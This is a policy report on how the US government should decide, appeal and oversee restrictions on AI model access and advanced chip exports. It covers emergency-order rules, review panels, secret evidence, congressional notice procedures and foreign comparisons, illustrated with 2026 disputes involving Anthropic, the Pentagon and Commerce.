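Money that Congress appropriates can still be withheld, and a new office would be as exposed to that risk as BIS is. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million that Congress had approved for BIS, about 10.5% of the bureau's budget, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter.

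### Adding powers in stages

The president shouldn't wait for Congress to choose between the designs. The best-documented faults are missing information and too few staff, and he can start to fix both with a shared case system and a better budget request. If those fixes don't work, the government can add a secretariat, and then a deciding office.

| Step | What changes | Who can order it | Move to the next step if |
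|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Common file | Every department uses the same definitions and case system; nine months to build, then six to measure | President | More than 10% of AI cases miss a deadline, or departments recommend refusal for lack of information in more than 5% |
| 2. Secretariat | About 15 staff keep the file, chase late replies and certify votes; measure for 12 months | President | More than 10% of contested cases still take over 90 days, or departments miss the publication deadline more than twice |
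| 3. Deciding office | A Director decides AI cases | Congress | |

The percentages are judgement calls. Officials should set them before the first step begins, because a department that prefers the current arrangement could otherwise call any results acceptable.

Every trigger should have a staffing condition. If fewer than 90% of BIS's licensing posts are filled, or the secretariat is understaffed, the measurement period should start again. Otherwise Congress might create an office to fix delays caused by vacancies. But the president could keep restarting the period by leaving posts vacant, so it should restart only once at each step.

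If a department blocks a final decision for more than 30 days, as Commerce may have done with Megaspeed, the government should move to the next step without waiting for statistics. More staff and better software don't help when a senior official doesn't want to act.

Someone outside BIS also has to track the data on which the triggers depend. When Transport Topics reported on the delays, the bureau had not published its annual reports for 2024 or 2025. A bill introduced in April 2026 would require quarterly public figures on licence numbers and processing times, according to congress.wiki's *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026). Those figures would provide much of the data for the triggers if BIS reported AI cases separately.

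The obvious objection is that this takes too long. It would take 27 months: nine to build the system, six to measure it and twelve for the secretariat. If work began in January 2027, the deciding office couldn't open before April 2029 unless a serious failure brought it forward, and developers would have released and replaced several generations of models by then. Congress would then still have to pass a law, a stage the Obama reforms never reached.

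Congress could avoid that last delay by passing the law now and leaving the office's powers dormant until the failures occur. GAO would publish the figures, and the president would certify that they had crossed the threshold. The certification should come from the president because the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that the head of GAO, whom Congress can remove, can't exercise executive power. A president who preferred the committee might refuse to certify. The law should therefore require the president to explain any refusal to Congress within 30 days, so that it is at least clear who is responsible.

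## Appeals and emergency orders

Both designs let a department appeal when it loses a dispute, but neither yet gives any recourse to the developer that has to close its customers' accounts, or to those customers. Current law gives developers and customers four ways to object, none of which would have worked well in June 2026.

| Route | Who can use it | Who decides | Deadline for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
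| Appeal within Commerce, under part 756 of the export regulations | Anyone whom a BIS action directly harms | The Under Secretary who runs BIS | "A reasonable time" |
| Request to leave the Entity List | The listed party | The End-User Review Committee, unanimously | None that the party can enforce |
| Request for reconsideration by OFAC | The blocked party | OFAC | None |
| Lawsuit | Anyone with a concrete injury | A federal judge | None |

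A company has 45 days to appeal under part 756. The Under Secretary can hold an informal hearing and must give written reasons for his ruling. Filing an appeal does not suspend the original decision, but he may suspend it while he considers the appeal. This route would have been awkward for Anthropic because it would have had to ask Kessler, the Under Secretary, to overrule his boss, Lutnick, who had signed the letter.

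Part 756 doesn't cover the Entity List, so a listed company writes to the committee that listed it. The committee's answer is final within the department. OFAC is a little more flexible. A blocked company can argue that the evidence was weak or that its circumstances have changed, and it can offer a remedy, such as removing a director.

### What a judge can review

Courts usually review federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge set aside a decision that is arbitrary, lacks evidence or goes beyond the agency's statute. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) exempts most export control decisions from that act, but decisions by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) are still subject to it. A company whose bank accounts are frozen by OFAC can ask a judge whether the evidence supports the decision, while a company on the Entity List generally can't, even though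 its penalty is lighter.

Under ECRA, a company can still claim only that the government violated the Constitution or that the agency acted entirely beyond its powers. The second claim is very hard to win, because the company has to show a clear violation of a specific command in the statute, and a better reading of the statute isn't enough. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese company that BIS had listed over alleged forced labour argued that ECRA doesn't allow listings on human rights grounds. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the listing.

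BIS's old advisory opinions make a good case that using a hosted model remotely isn't an export, and that case might well win under ordinary review. But Congress never specifically told Commerce not to treat remote use as an export, so a judge could think that Lutnick had misread the law and still leave his letter in force.

### The right to see unclassified evidence

Companies do better with constitutional claims, but mostly they win only an explanation of the decision. In 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near airspace that the Navy used. President Obama ordered it to sell them. The law barred courts from reviewing his decision, but in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls could still challenge the procedure. The government had to warn the company, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply, but could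 withhold the classified evidence. The two sides settled in 2015, so no court decided whether the wind farms were a threat.

In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, decided in August 2026, Judge Garcia (2026) applied the same rule to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The Pentagon had listed Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, without first showing it the evidence. The Pentagon's lawyers argued that a warning would let companies hide their ties to the Chinese state. That might be true of a shell company, but Hesai is publicly traded and had already been on the list for eight months when the Pentagon relisted it. Garcia wrote that officials can postpone notice if they show a particular need in that case. He also refused to call the error harmless, because nobody could know what Hesai would have said.

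DJI, the drone maker, lost on the same point four days earlier. It had argued only that the listing shut it out of its trade, whereas Hesai pointed to the government contracts it could no longer seek. *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation* (McNabb, 2026) reports that DJI won one of its four arguments. But both companies were still on the list when their cases went back for more work, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Litigator of the Week* (2026). If an appeals body can only send a decision back, the original decision will often still apply to a company that wins its appeal.

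### One company, two statutes

The Pentagon used two procurement laws to shut Anthropic out of defence work in March 2026. Anthropic challenged both on 9 March and got opposite results.

| | Federal court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must officials fear covert sabotage? | Yes | No |
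| Skipping advance notice | Unlawful, because nothing was urgent | Harmless, because Anthropic could reply later |
| Result | Judge set the designation aside and barred officials from enforcing it | Exclusion stands, by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026) shows what happens when officials don't ask a company about their concerns. The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo, which warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation. The company had no access to its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, and the government later dropped the claim. Lin found that Anthropic could have cleared this up if anyone had given it the chance. The memo's author, Emil Michael, was also negotiating the Pentagon's contract with Anthropic. Under Pentagon rules, the department's intelligence chief should have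 made the assessment.

Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority concluded instead that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

The majority also thought good intentions didn't matter under the broader statute. Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon will need new versions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

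The ruling on notice is hard to reconcile with the *Hesai* decision, which the same court issued five weeks earlier. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth rejected its arguments on 3 June. The majority reasoned that because the company had already lost that argument, it couldn't show that an earlier hearing would have helped. The cases do differ, because Hesai never got to reply to the Pentagon. But an official who has publicly called a company a security risk has strong reasons not to change his mind three months later, so a hearing before the decision is worth much more than one after it.

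The full D.C. Circuit may reconsider the ruling. In its petition for rehearing of 13 October, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. He relies on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive, which is suggestive but a small sample.

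The two courts also worked at very different speeds. Lin blocked the measures within about two and a half weeks of the filing. According to the dates in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit took 30 days to refuse a suspension and 200 days to decide the case, despite an expedited schedule.

### The customer who sued

Anthropic negotiated over the June export controls instead of challenging them in court, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also get faster results by negotiating. The June case supports this, since 18 days is much shorter than 200. But a company that negotiates under an order with no end date is in a weak position, and no court decides whether the order was legal.

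On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, asked a federal court in Washington to restore its access while its case ran (Mealey's, *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored*, 2026). The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada (The Next Web, 2026). In its complaint, the company claims a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argues that Commerce exceeded its authority under ECRA (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026).

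Unlike a developer, a customer has to show that the government, not the supplier, caused its loss. Legion argues, in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, that Anthropic "took no independent action" and simply obeyed an order under threat. That seems convincing for the Canadian developers, whom the letter covered directly, but a bit less so for Legion's American staff, who lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners.

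Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, and there is no public sign of a ruling. The government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion can reply that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, and courts are often wary of dismissing a case when an agency could easily repeat what it did. Even if Legion wins that point, it will have regained access through Anthropic's negotiations rather than through the court.

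### Evidence the company can't see

An appeal offers little protection if the government can win it with secret evidence. American judges usually review such evidence with no one present to challenge it. Other legal systems have tried to improve on this practice.

| System | Who tests the secret evidence | What the affected party learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| American courts | The judge alone | The unclassified evidence | Nobody challenges the secret part |
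| Britain's closed hearings | A security-cleared "special advocate" | Often a summary of the main allegations | The advocate can rarely consult the client after seeing the file |
| UN Ombudsperson | One independent official | Whatever governments agree to release | Covers only the Islamic State and al-Qaeda list |
| EU courts | The judges | The reasons, with supporting evidence or a summary | Governments may withhold the file even from the court |

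Britain first used special advocates in deportation cases in the late 1990s and extended them to ordinary civil cases in 2013. The advocate sees all the evidence, including any kept secret from the excluded party, and argues for that party. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that a person under a control order, a kind of partial house arrest, must be told enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. Special advocates have long complained that they have trouble getting expert help, which would be a serious problem in a case about what a model can do.

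The UN Ombudsperson can't cancel a sanction, but if she recommends removing a name, it comes off the list after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee agrees to keep it or one of them takes the matter to the Security Council. Inaction, which usually keeps a name on the list, therefore removes it. But she depends on governments to show her their intelligence, and some don't.

The EU's courts went furthest in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU froze in 2001 after the UN listed him. In 2008 they ruled that he was entitled to know the reasons and contest them. In 2013 they added that at least one reason must have a solid factual basis, and that a court can't rely on evidence that the authorities withhold from it. By then the UN's Ombudsperson had reviewed his case and the UN had taken him off its list, eleven years after adding him.

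For AI cases, the best combination is a British-style special advocate, a cleared technical expert to help them, and the EU's rule that evidence withheld from the judges doesn't count. The company should always get an unclassified summary. Secrecy may matter less often than officials expect. In the California case, the government filed its entire record on the public docket. In June, Anthropic knew about the jailbreak, and the sensitive part was presumably what the NSA knew about who might use it.

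### A review panel

The appeals body cannot belong to the office or department whose decisions it reviews. An independent board inside the executive branch is the usual answer, but it would have trouble staying independent if the president could fire its members. The Supreme Court also held in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) that officials below the top rank cannot make final decisions for the executive branch that no superior can review.

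Sitting federal judges avoid both problems. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves national security wiretaps, already uses them. The Chief Justice picks 11 judges from the ordinary federal courts, and they take turns hearing cases in secure premises. A panel of three judges from a similar pool could hear AI access cases. They would lack technical expertise, so each case should also have a neutral expert from a federally funded research centre.

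The statute would need these rules:

1. A developer, a supplier or a listed company may appeal. So may any customer, American or foreign, that had a contract for the restricted service when the order took effect. The panel combines similar appeals and picks one customer to lead them.
2. The panel decides for itself what the law means. It upholds findings of fact if the whole file, including the secret part, contains substantial evidence for them. It asks whether a workable narrower measure was available, but leaves it to officials to decide how much risk is acceptable.
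3. The panel and the special advocate see the whole file. The government may withdraw a document instead of showing it to them, but then can't rely on it.
4. The panel may cancel a decision, suspend all or part of it, or send it back. A decision that goes back lapses after 15 days unless officials replace it.
5. The panel rules on a request to suspend an emergency order within three days, and on the full appeal within 14. In other cases it has 30 days.

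The first rule has to mention foreign customers because the Constitution probably won't protect them. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no constitutional rights, so a bank in Frankfurt would need Congress to give it a right to appeal. The panel couldn't hear from all of the millions of people who use these models, so appeals are limited to customers with contracts for a specific service, though this may seem hard on ordinary users.

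The panel's most dangerous power is suspending bans. If it suspends a ban on exporting weights or chips and the government later wins, nobody can get back what was exported, so the panel shouldn't suspend those bans before it has decided the whole case. It can suspend bans on remote use more readily because the provider can cut off access again. But cutting off access wouldn't recover an attack tool that a user had already obtained, so the panel should start by restoring access to users whose identity the provider has checked.

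The president could introduce a weaker version without Congress by sending appeals against is-informed letters to a reviewer outside Commerce, with the same deadlines, and requiring BIS to hand over its unclassified evidence. But he couldn't restore the court review that ECRA removed, and he could fire the reviewer.

### Rules for emergency orders

Officials sometimes have to act before anyone can hold a hearing. Under the law on supply-chain risks, an agency head who finds an urgent national security interest can already postpone notice, but must give it as soon as practicable afterwards. This provision is too loose, because "urgent" and "practicable" can mean almost anything and the exclusion doesn't expire.

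A better set of rules for AI access would be:

1. The Director of the AI office may issue an emergency order, or the Commerce Secretary if there is no such office. The head of a second agency with relevant expertise, outside the issuer's department, must agree in writing. If that agency refuses, only the president can go ahead.
2. The order names the model and version, summarises the evidence, and explains what harm is likely within the next 21 days. An official who is negotiating a contract with the company can't write the assessment.
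3. It explains why a weaker measure wouldn't work, and how much the model adds to what anyone can already download.
4. Before signing, officials ask the company what it can carry out in time, unless the warning itself would be dangerous.
5. The company gets the unclassified evidence within 24 hours.
6. The order expires after seven days. Officials may renew it once, for 14 days, if the second agency agrees again and CAISI or the NSA has tested the model.
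7. After 21 days only an ordinary decision can keep the restriction in place. Officials can't issue a second emergency order on the same evidence.

The fourth rule is needed because the narrowest order on paper may not be the narrowest in practice. Lutnick's letter, for example, covered only foreigners but led to a shutdown. An order to block requests for exploit code, or to limit the model to customers who had proved their identity, might have left far more people with access. HSF Kramer note that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship. This could make an order limited to foreigners workable next time, though users will have to hand over more personal data.

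The order also has to be worth its cost while it lasts. Suppose, as before, that each day without the model costs $1 million and a successful attack would do $1 billion of harm. The order is then worth its cost only if it cuts the chance of a successful attack by more than 0.1 percentage points a day, or about 2 points over 21 days. If hackers could get the same help from a model they had already downloaded, as Anthropic believed in June, the order might prevent almost no attacks.

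The office would normally have more than twenty-one days to decide, and a committee takes far longer than that. The ordinary case would therefore have to open on the same day as the emergency order and go to the front of the queue.

### The June order under these rules

The following timetable assumes that Anthropic would have appealed on the Monday after the letter.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Under the proposed rules |
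|---|---|---|
| Friday 12 June | Lutnick sends the letter | The NSA agrees in writing; officials ask Anthropic what it can do |
| Saturday 13 June | Both models are off for everyone | Anthropic gets the unclassified evidence |
| Monday 15 June | Talks continue | Anthropic appeals and asks for a suspension |
| Thursday 18 June | House members ask about the legal basis | The panel rules on the suspension |
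| Friday 19 June | Both models are still off | The order lapses unless officials renew it with test results |
| Friday 26 June | Mythos 5 returns for approved organisations | |
| Monday 29 June | | The panel decides the full appeal |
| Tuesday 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls | |
| Friday 3 July | | Last day of any emergency order |

A 30-day appeal would have ended on 15 July, more than two weeks after the controls ended. The 14-day ruling would have come only one day before Lutnick gave up. Only the three-day ruling on suspension could have changed anything.

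The panel would probably have helped users of Mythos 5 most. They were known partners, so the panel would have had a strong case for restoring their access on 18 June, eight days before Lutnick did. It would have had a similarly strong case for restoring access for Anthropic's foreign staff.

Fable 5 is a harder case because, if the NSA had confirmed the jailbreak, three judges would have been reluctant to restore public access to the model within a week. Officials could have renewed the order until 3 July, three days longer than the real one lasted. Fable 5's users would have benefited mainly because the government would have had to test the model and explain its decision by 19 June. The model might have returned earlier if the tests had supported Anthropic, or if the company had offered to switch off the risky functions.

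These requirements should not slow officials much when hours count, because most apply only after the order takes effect. The NSA had reportedly checked the jailbreak before Lutnick's letter went out, so getting its written consent would have added minutes. The call to Anthropic might have added an hour, and officials were talking to the company anyway.

In the following days, the few people at the NSA and CAISI who understand the flaw would have to prepare evidence for judges when they are busiest, and some of them would rather be fixing it. The panel could also make a mistake and restore access too early. Both problems are good reasons to keep the first hearing short and limit it to the suspension. But a cautious official may find it easier to sign an order that ends in a week than one with no end date, so the rules could make some emergency action faster.

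A bigger gap is that officials can often get what they want without issuing an order. The government's request that OpenAI limit the launch of GPT-5.6, for example, left OpenAI's other customers with nothing to appeal. The statute should treat any government request to withhold a model for more than seven days as an order and require officials to put it in writing. Developers who want good relations with the government may still choose not to appeal, but their customers could.

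## Building in oversight by the legislature

A company that loses access to a model can appeal, but nobody appeals when officials approve a sale they should have refused, because the exporter and the buyer are content and the public rarely hears about it. In the United States, catching such mistakes is mostly up to Congress, which has split that work among its committees much as it split the powers among the agencies.

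### Which committees oversee which agencies

| Agency | House committee | Senate committee | What they can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Foreign Affairs | Banking | Any licence file, on request |
| OFAC | Foreign Affairs for sanctions law, Financial Services for the Treasury | Banking | The president's regular reports on each national emergency; no comparable right to individual files |
| Pentagon | Armed Services | Armed Services | Budgets, contracts and classified programmes |
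| NSA and other intelligence agencies | Intelligence | Intelligence | Secret activities, which the agencies must report |
| NIST, including CAISI | Science | Commerce | Budgets and general work; no special right to companies' test results |
| CISA | Homeland Security | Homeland Security | Budgets and briefings on cyber threats |

The appropriations committees also oversee every agency through its budget, but different subcommittees handle Commerce, Treasury and Defense.

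The committees that oversee BIS have the strongest right to information. Under ECRA, BIS must give them licence applications and other export records if the chair or the senior minority member asks. In July 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on Senate Banking, used this right to demand records about a loophole in the controls on chip factories, according to Senate Banking Committee Democrats' *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). Since January 2025, factories such as TSMC's were supposed to presume that an advanced chip needed a licence unless they had checked the customer. The loophole arose because that presumption relied on the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had stopped enforcing. BIS tightened the rules for factories four months after Warren's letter, though the letter may have had little to do with it.

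A committee can also issue subpoenas. Most House chairs can do this alone, but the chairs of Senate Banking and Senate Commerce generally need the senior minority member's agreement or a vote, according to *Democrats Flip the Senate*, by the law firm Jenner & Block. Each committee can change its rules in January.

These powers work best when a case involves only one agency. After the June letter to Anthropic, House Foreign Affairs could demand BIS's file, the intelligence committees could ask what the NSA knew about the jailbreak, and House Science could ask CAISI about its tests, but no committee had a clear right to information from all three agencies.

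### A joint committee or a shared report

In September, Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan Senate select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026). In a letter of 19 November, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) proposed one that would complement the existing committees. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is running for Senate majority leader, prefers a joint committee (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026). A joint committee would make more sense for AI access, because a Senate select committee would leave oversight in the House as divided as before.

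The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons and nuclear power for both chambers of Congress from 1946 to 1977, is a good precedent. It could write bills, and the executive branch had to keep it fully informed. Its members became experts, but they also became champions of the industry they were supposed to watch, and Congress abolished the committee.

Secrecy would make the same problem more likely with AI. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) criticise Chuck Schumer for conducting much of the Senate's AI work behind closed doors as majority leader in 2023. A committee on AI access would have to close hearings that discuss intelligence or unreleased models, but it should hold the rest in public.

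Sending one report to all the committees would be easier than creating a joint committee. The requirement would be easy to draft because the U.S. Code's *Definitions* for security-clearance law already group the intelligence, armed services, appropriations and homeland security committees under a single term. The U.S. Code's *General Congressional oversight provisions* also require the intelligence committees to alert other committees to matters that need their attention. Congress should start with a shared report because it doesn't require any chair to give up power. If the committees then keep holding separate hearings on the same case, the argument for a joint committee will be much stronger.

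### Seven tools

The table puts the main tools in rough order of strength.

| Tool | What Congress gains | Cost in time | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic report | A view of patterns across many cases | None for the case | Low, if company details stay confidential |
| Notice after a decision | The facts while they are fresh | None for the case | Low to moderate |
| Notice before a decision | A chance to object privately | A few days | Moderate: a leak could warn the buyer |
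| Waiting period | Time for questions and a hearing | Usually 15 to 30 days | Higher, because more people know for longer |
| Vote to disapprove | A public position, and a block if it becomes law | Little beyond the waiting period | High: members debate the sale in public |
| Expiry unless renewed | Power to end a control by doing nothing | None until the date approaches | Low |
| Control of funds | Leverage over almost any official | Large, if it leaves licensing posts empty | Low |

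The right oversight tool depends partly on whether officials are releasing something or restricting it. A chip shipment can wait 30 days and can't be undone, so Congress should be notified beforehand. For an emergency restriction on a model, notifying Congress within a day or two afterward is enough.

Expiry is powerful because legislators who want to end a control don't have to win a vote. But it can backfire. Congress meant the expiry date in the law before ECRA to force regular debate about export controls, but when that law lapsed in August 2001, presidents kept the controls going under emergency powers until 2018. Emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, which the president can do alone. The one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force.

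Expiry dates therefore suit new and contested powers better than the whole system. The Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act, for example, would expire after ten years.

Control of funds is the legislature's strongest tool but also its clumsiest. If Congress cuts BIS's budget over one licence it dislikes, every exporter waits longer for a decision. It is better to withhold something that senior officials will miss. In December 2025, Congress withheld a quarter of the defence secretary's travel budget until the Pentagon handed over videos of its strikes on boats.

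### What Congress is told now

U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) requires the Commerce Secretary to give legislators an annual report on some export licences. The report must list each application with the exporter, item, buyer and buyer's location, estimated value, decision and filing date. It must also give the results of end-use checks, in which officials verify what happened to the goods. Only the total figures can be made public, and Commerce leaves out anything that might endanger an investigation.

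The first report was due by 19 August 2026, but there is no public sign that Commerce delivered it. Commerce may have done so privately, since most of the report would be confidential. The duty to report also applies only if money is available.

The bigger weakness is the report's narrow scope. It covers only buyers that are both in a country under a US arms embargo and on the Entity List or BIS's list of military end-users. It therefore leaves out sales to an unlisted Chinese cloud company, and sales to Megaspeed, which BIS has now listed but which is in Singapore. It also leaves out is-informed letters and remote use of models. Only the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees receive the report.

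In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed that BIS give the relevant committees all the information about any licence for exports to a company on the Entity List within 30 days of granting it. If BIS had granted such a licence on 20 August 2025, the committees would have known by 19 September. Under the annual report, they might have waited until the following August.

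But the commission's proposal also depends on the Entity List, so it would miss many of the most important chip sales. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records showing that BIS had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) points out that the entries were marked "Approved, not shipped", so they don't prove that any chips arrived. They do show that the public can learn about approvals on this scale six months late. A notice rule should be based on the buyer's country and the amount of computing power, whether or not the buyer is on a list.

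### How Congress reviews arms sales

Congress gets much more warning about weapons sales. Under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, the executive branch must notify Congress before it completes a large sale or licenses a company to make one. For most of the past two decades, the thresholds for most buyers have been $14 million for major equipment such as missiles and $50 million for other arms and services. For NATO members and a few other close allies, they have been $25 million and $100 million. In 2025, the Trump administration asked Congress to raise the thresholds.

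After the formal notice, the sale must wait 30 days, or 15 for close allies. Congress can pass a joint resolution of disapproval during that time, and any senator can force the Senate to vote on whether to take one up. Congress can also pass a law to stop the sale at any time before delivery. The chair and senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee can jointly ask for another notice 30 days before the weapons ship.

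The most effective stage of review has no basis in the statute. The State Department has traditionally shown planned sales to the leaders of the two committees before the formal notice, and any of them could delay a sale by raising questions. This check works only while the administration follows the custom.

Congress originally had a much stronger power, because both chambers could block a sale by passing a resolution that the president did not have to sign. It lost that power as a result of *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about Jagdish Chadha, a student who had overstayed his visa. Immigration officials suspended his deportation, but the law let either chamber of Congress overrule them, and in 1975 the House did. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional because both chambers must pass any measure that changes someone's legal rights and present it to the president.

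Congress rewrote the arms-sales law in 1986 to comply with the ruling. The president can now veto a resolution blocking a sale, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Also in 1986, Congress voted to block a missile sale to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution and dropped the Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from the package to win votes, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him.

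The president can also skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency. In 2019 President Trump did this for about $8 billion of sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. Congress passed three resolutions against the sales, and he vetoed all of them. No resolution of disapproval has stopped an arms sale.

Still, Reagan gave up the Stingers, and administrations sometimes delay or shrink a sale to avoid a fight with Congress. The procedure has some value even when Congress lacks the votes to block a sale, because it requires the administration to explain the sale before delivery.

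### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of House Foreign Affairs, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, after Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. The committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026. That version copied the model for congressional review of arms sales. BIS would have to notify House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking before it licensed exports of advanced AI chips to China or another adversary, and Congress would then have 30 days to pass a joint resolution blocking the licence.

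Suppose BIS wants to license 50,000 H200s for a Chinese cloud company. The committees get the notice on day 0, question officials and perhaps hold a hearing. Both chambers might vote against the sale by day 25. But a president who wants the sale can veto the resolution. If everyone votes, an override takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 representatives in January. Hickenlooper's letter says they could have up to 56 senators. Even with those majorities, an override could need up to 31 House Republicans and would need at least 11 Republican senators.

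The bill has since moved into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had called for the defence bill to include strong export controls after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive (Parks, 2026, *Jeffries wants NDAA to include ‘ironclad export control’ with Jensen Huang back*). On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Huang testified before Scott's committee the same day. By 9 December, the House's final text of the defence bill included the AI OVERWATCH Act and two other export control bills. It was not yet law, but Congress was on track to pass it within days (The Business Times, 2026, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*).

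News reports on this version focus on a ban rather than a review. The ban would stop Nvidia and other chip makers from selling chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.

A ban avoids most of the problem that *Chadha* created. Under a review procedure, Congress has to override the president's veto each time it wants to block a sale. To impose a ban, it has to get only one bill past him, and he would find it hard to veto a ban included in a popular defence bill. He then can't approve the sales until the ban expires or Congress changes the law. This also makes a ban slow to adjust. If a Chinese company starts making equally good chips, American companies will lose sales for little benefit until Congress acts.

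The ban also leaves out the H200, a chip one generation older that BIS still licenses case by case. A 30-day review would make the most difference for those licences, so Congress should keep one for them whatever it does about Blackwell.

Arms-sale thresholds in dollars wouldn't suit chips very well. Today $14 million buys around 470 H200s at about $30,000 each, but it will buy far more computing power as prices fall. Reusing the threshold in the November data-centre rule, about 760 H200s, would be simpler because exporters already have to do the calculation.

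Notice rules can also have exceptions for trusted countries, since Congress doesn't need to review exports such as chips for a British university. In 2025 Congress dropped the arms-sales notices for exports under a special exemption for Australia and Britain, according to amendment notes in the U.S. Code.

### Auditors

Members of Congress rarely have time to read licence files, so they rely on auditors. Each large department has an inspector general, who can demand the department's records and who reports to both its head and Congress. Commerce's inspector general covers BIS and CAISI, Treasury's covers OFAC, and the NSA has its own.

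An inspector general works inside a department and can examine recent files, including classified ones, but generally only that department's. Commerce's inspector general could find out why a BIS official delayed a proposal, but couldn't easily find out what Treasury had told the official. Congress overcame this limit from 2000 to 2007 by having the inspectors general of several departments jointly review technology export controls every year. It could revive these joint reviews for AI.

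Inspectors general also have little job security. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found that the firings broke the law but didn't reinstate those who had sued.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress, so the president can't fire its staff. It can follow a case from one department to another, as it did in its audit of licence reviews. But its audits often take a year or more, and it can only recommend changes. Inspectors general are better for investigating recent failures, and GAO for judging whether the whole arrangement works.

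### Sweden and Britain

In Sweden, politicians give their views before officials decide difficult export cases. The Export Control Council, which has members from every party in parliament, advises the Inspectorate of Strategic Products, the agency that licenses exports of arms and dual-use goods. The head of the inspectorate chooses which of these cases to bring to the council. The foreign and defence ministries give their assessments, and the members discuss the cases in confidence. The inspectorate doesn't have to follow the council's advice, but it learns early whether a sale would cause a political row.

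The council adds little delay because it can discuss a case while the inspectorate is still working on it. The main drawback is that voters can't see what their representatives said. A party consulted in private may find it awkward to criticise the sale afterwards, and the official who picks the cases can leave out an embarrassing one.

Something similar could work in Washington, where the leaders of the foreign affairs committees already review arms sales informally. The Constitution doesn't let members of Congress exercise executive power, so their role would have to remain advisory. Trust is the harder problem, because a senator who dislikes a chip sale has good reason to tell a reporter, whereas Swedish officials can expect council members to keep quiet.

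British MPs examine export licences after ministers have granted them, using figures that the government publishes every quarter. Earlier MPs asked to see sensitive cases in advance, as happens in Sweden, but ministers refused. From 1999, four select committees met jointly to do this work, but they often struggled to get enough members of each committee to attend. This is a risk for any joint committee whose members are busy with other committees. The Business and Trade Committee took over in 2024 and now has a sub-committee for economic security and export controls.

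### What the new Congress has announced

Democrats will control both chambers of the Congress elected in November 2026, which takes office on 3 January. Its leaders have said a lot about Nvidia but much less about how agencies should handle hosted models.

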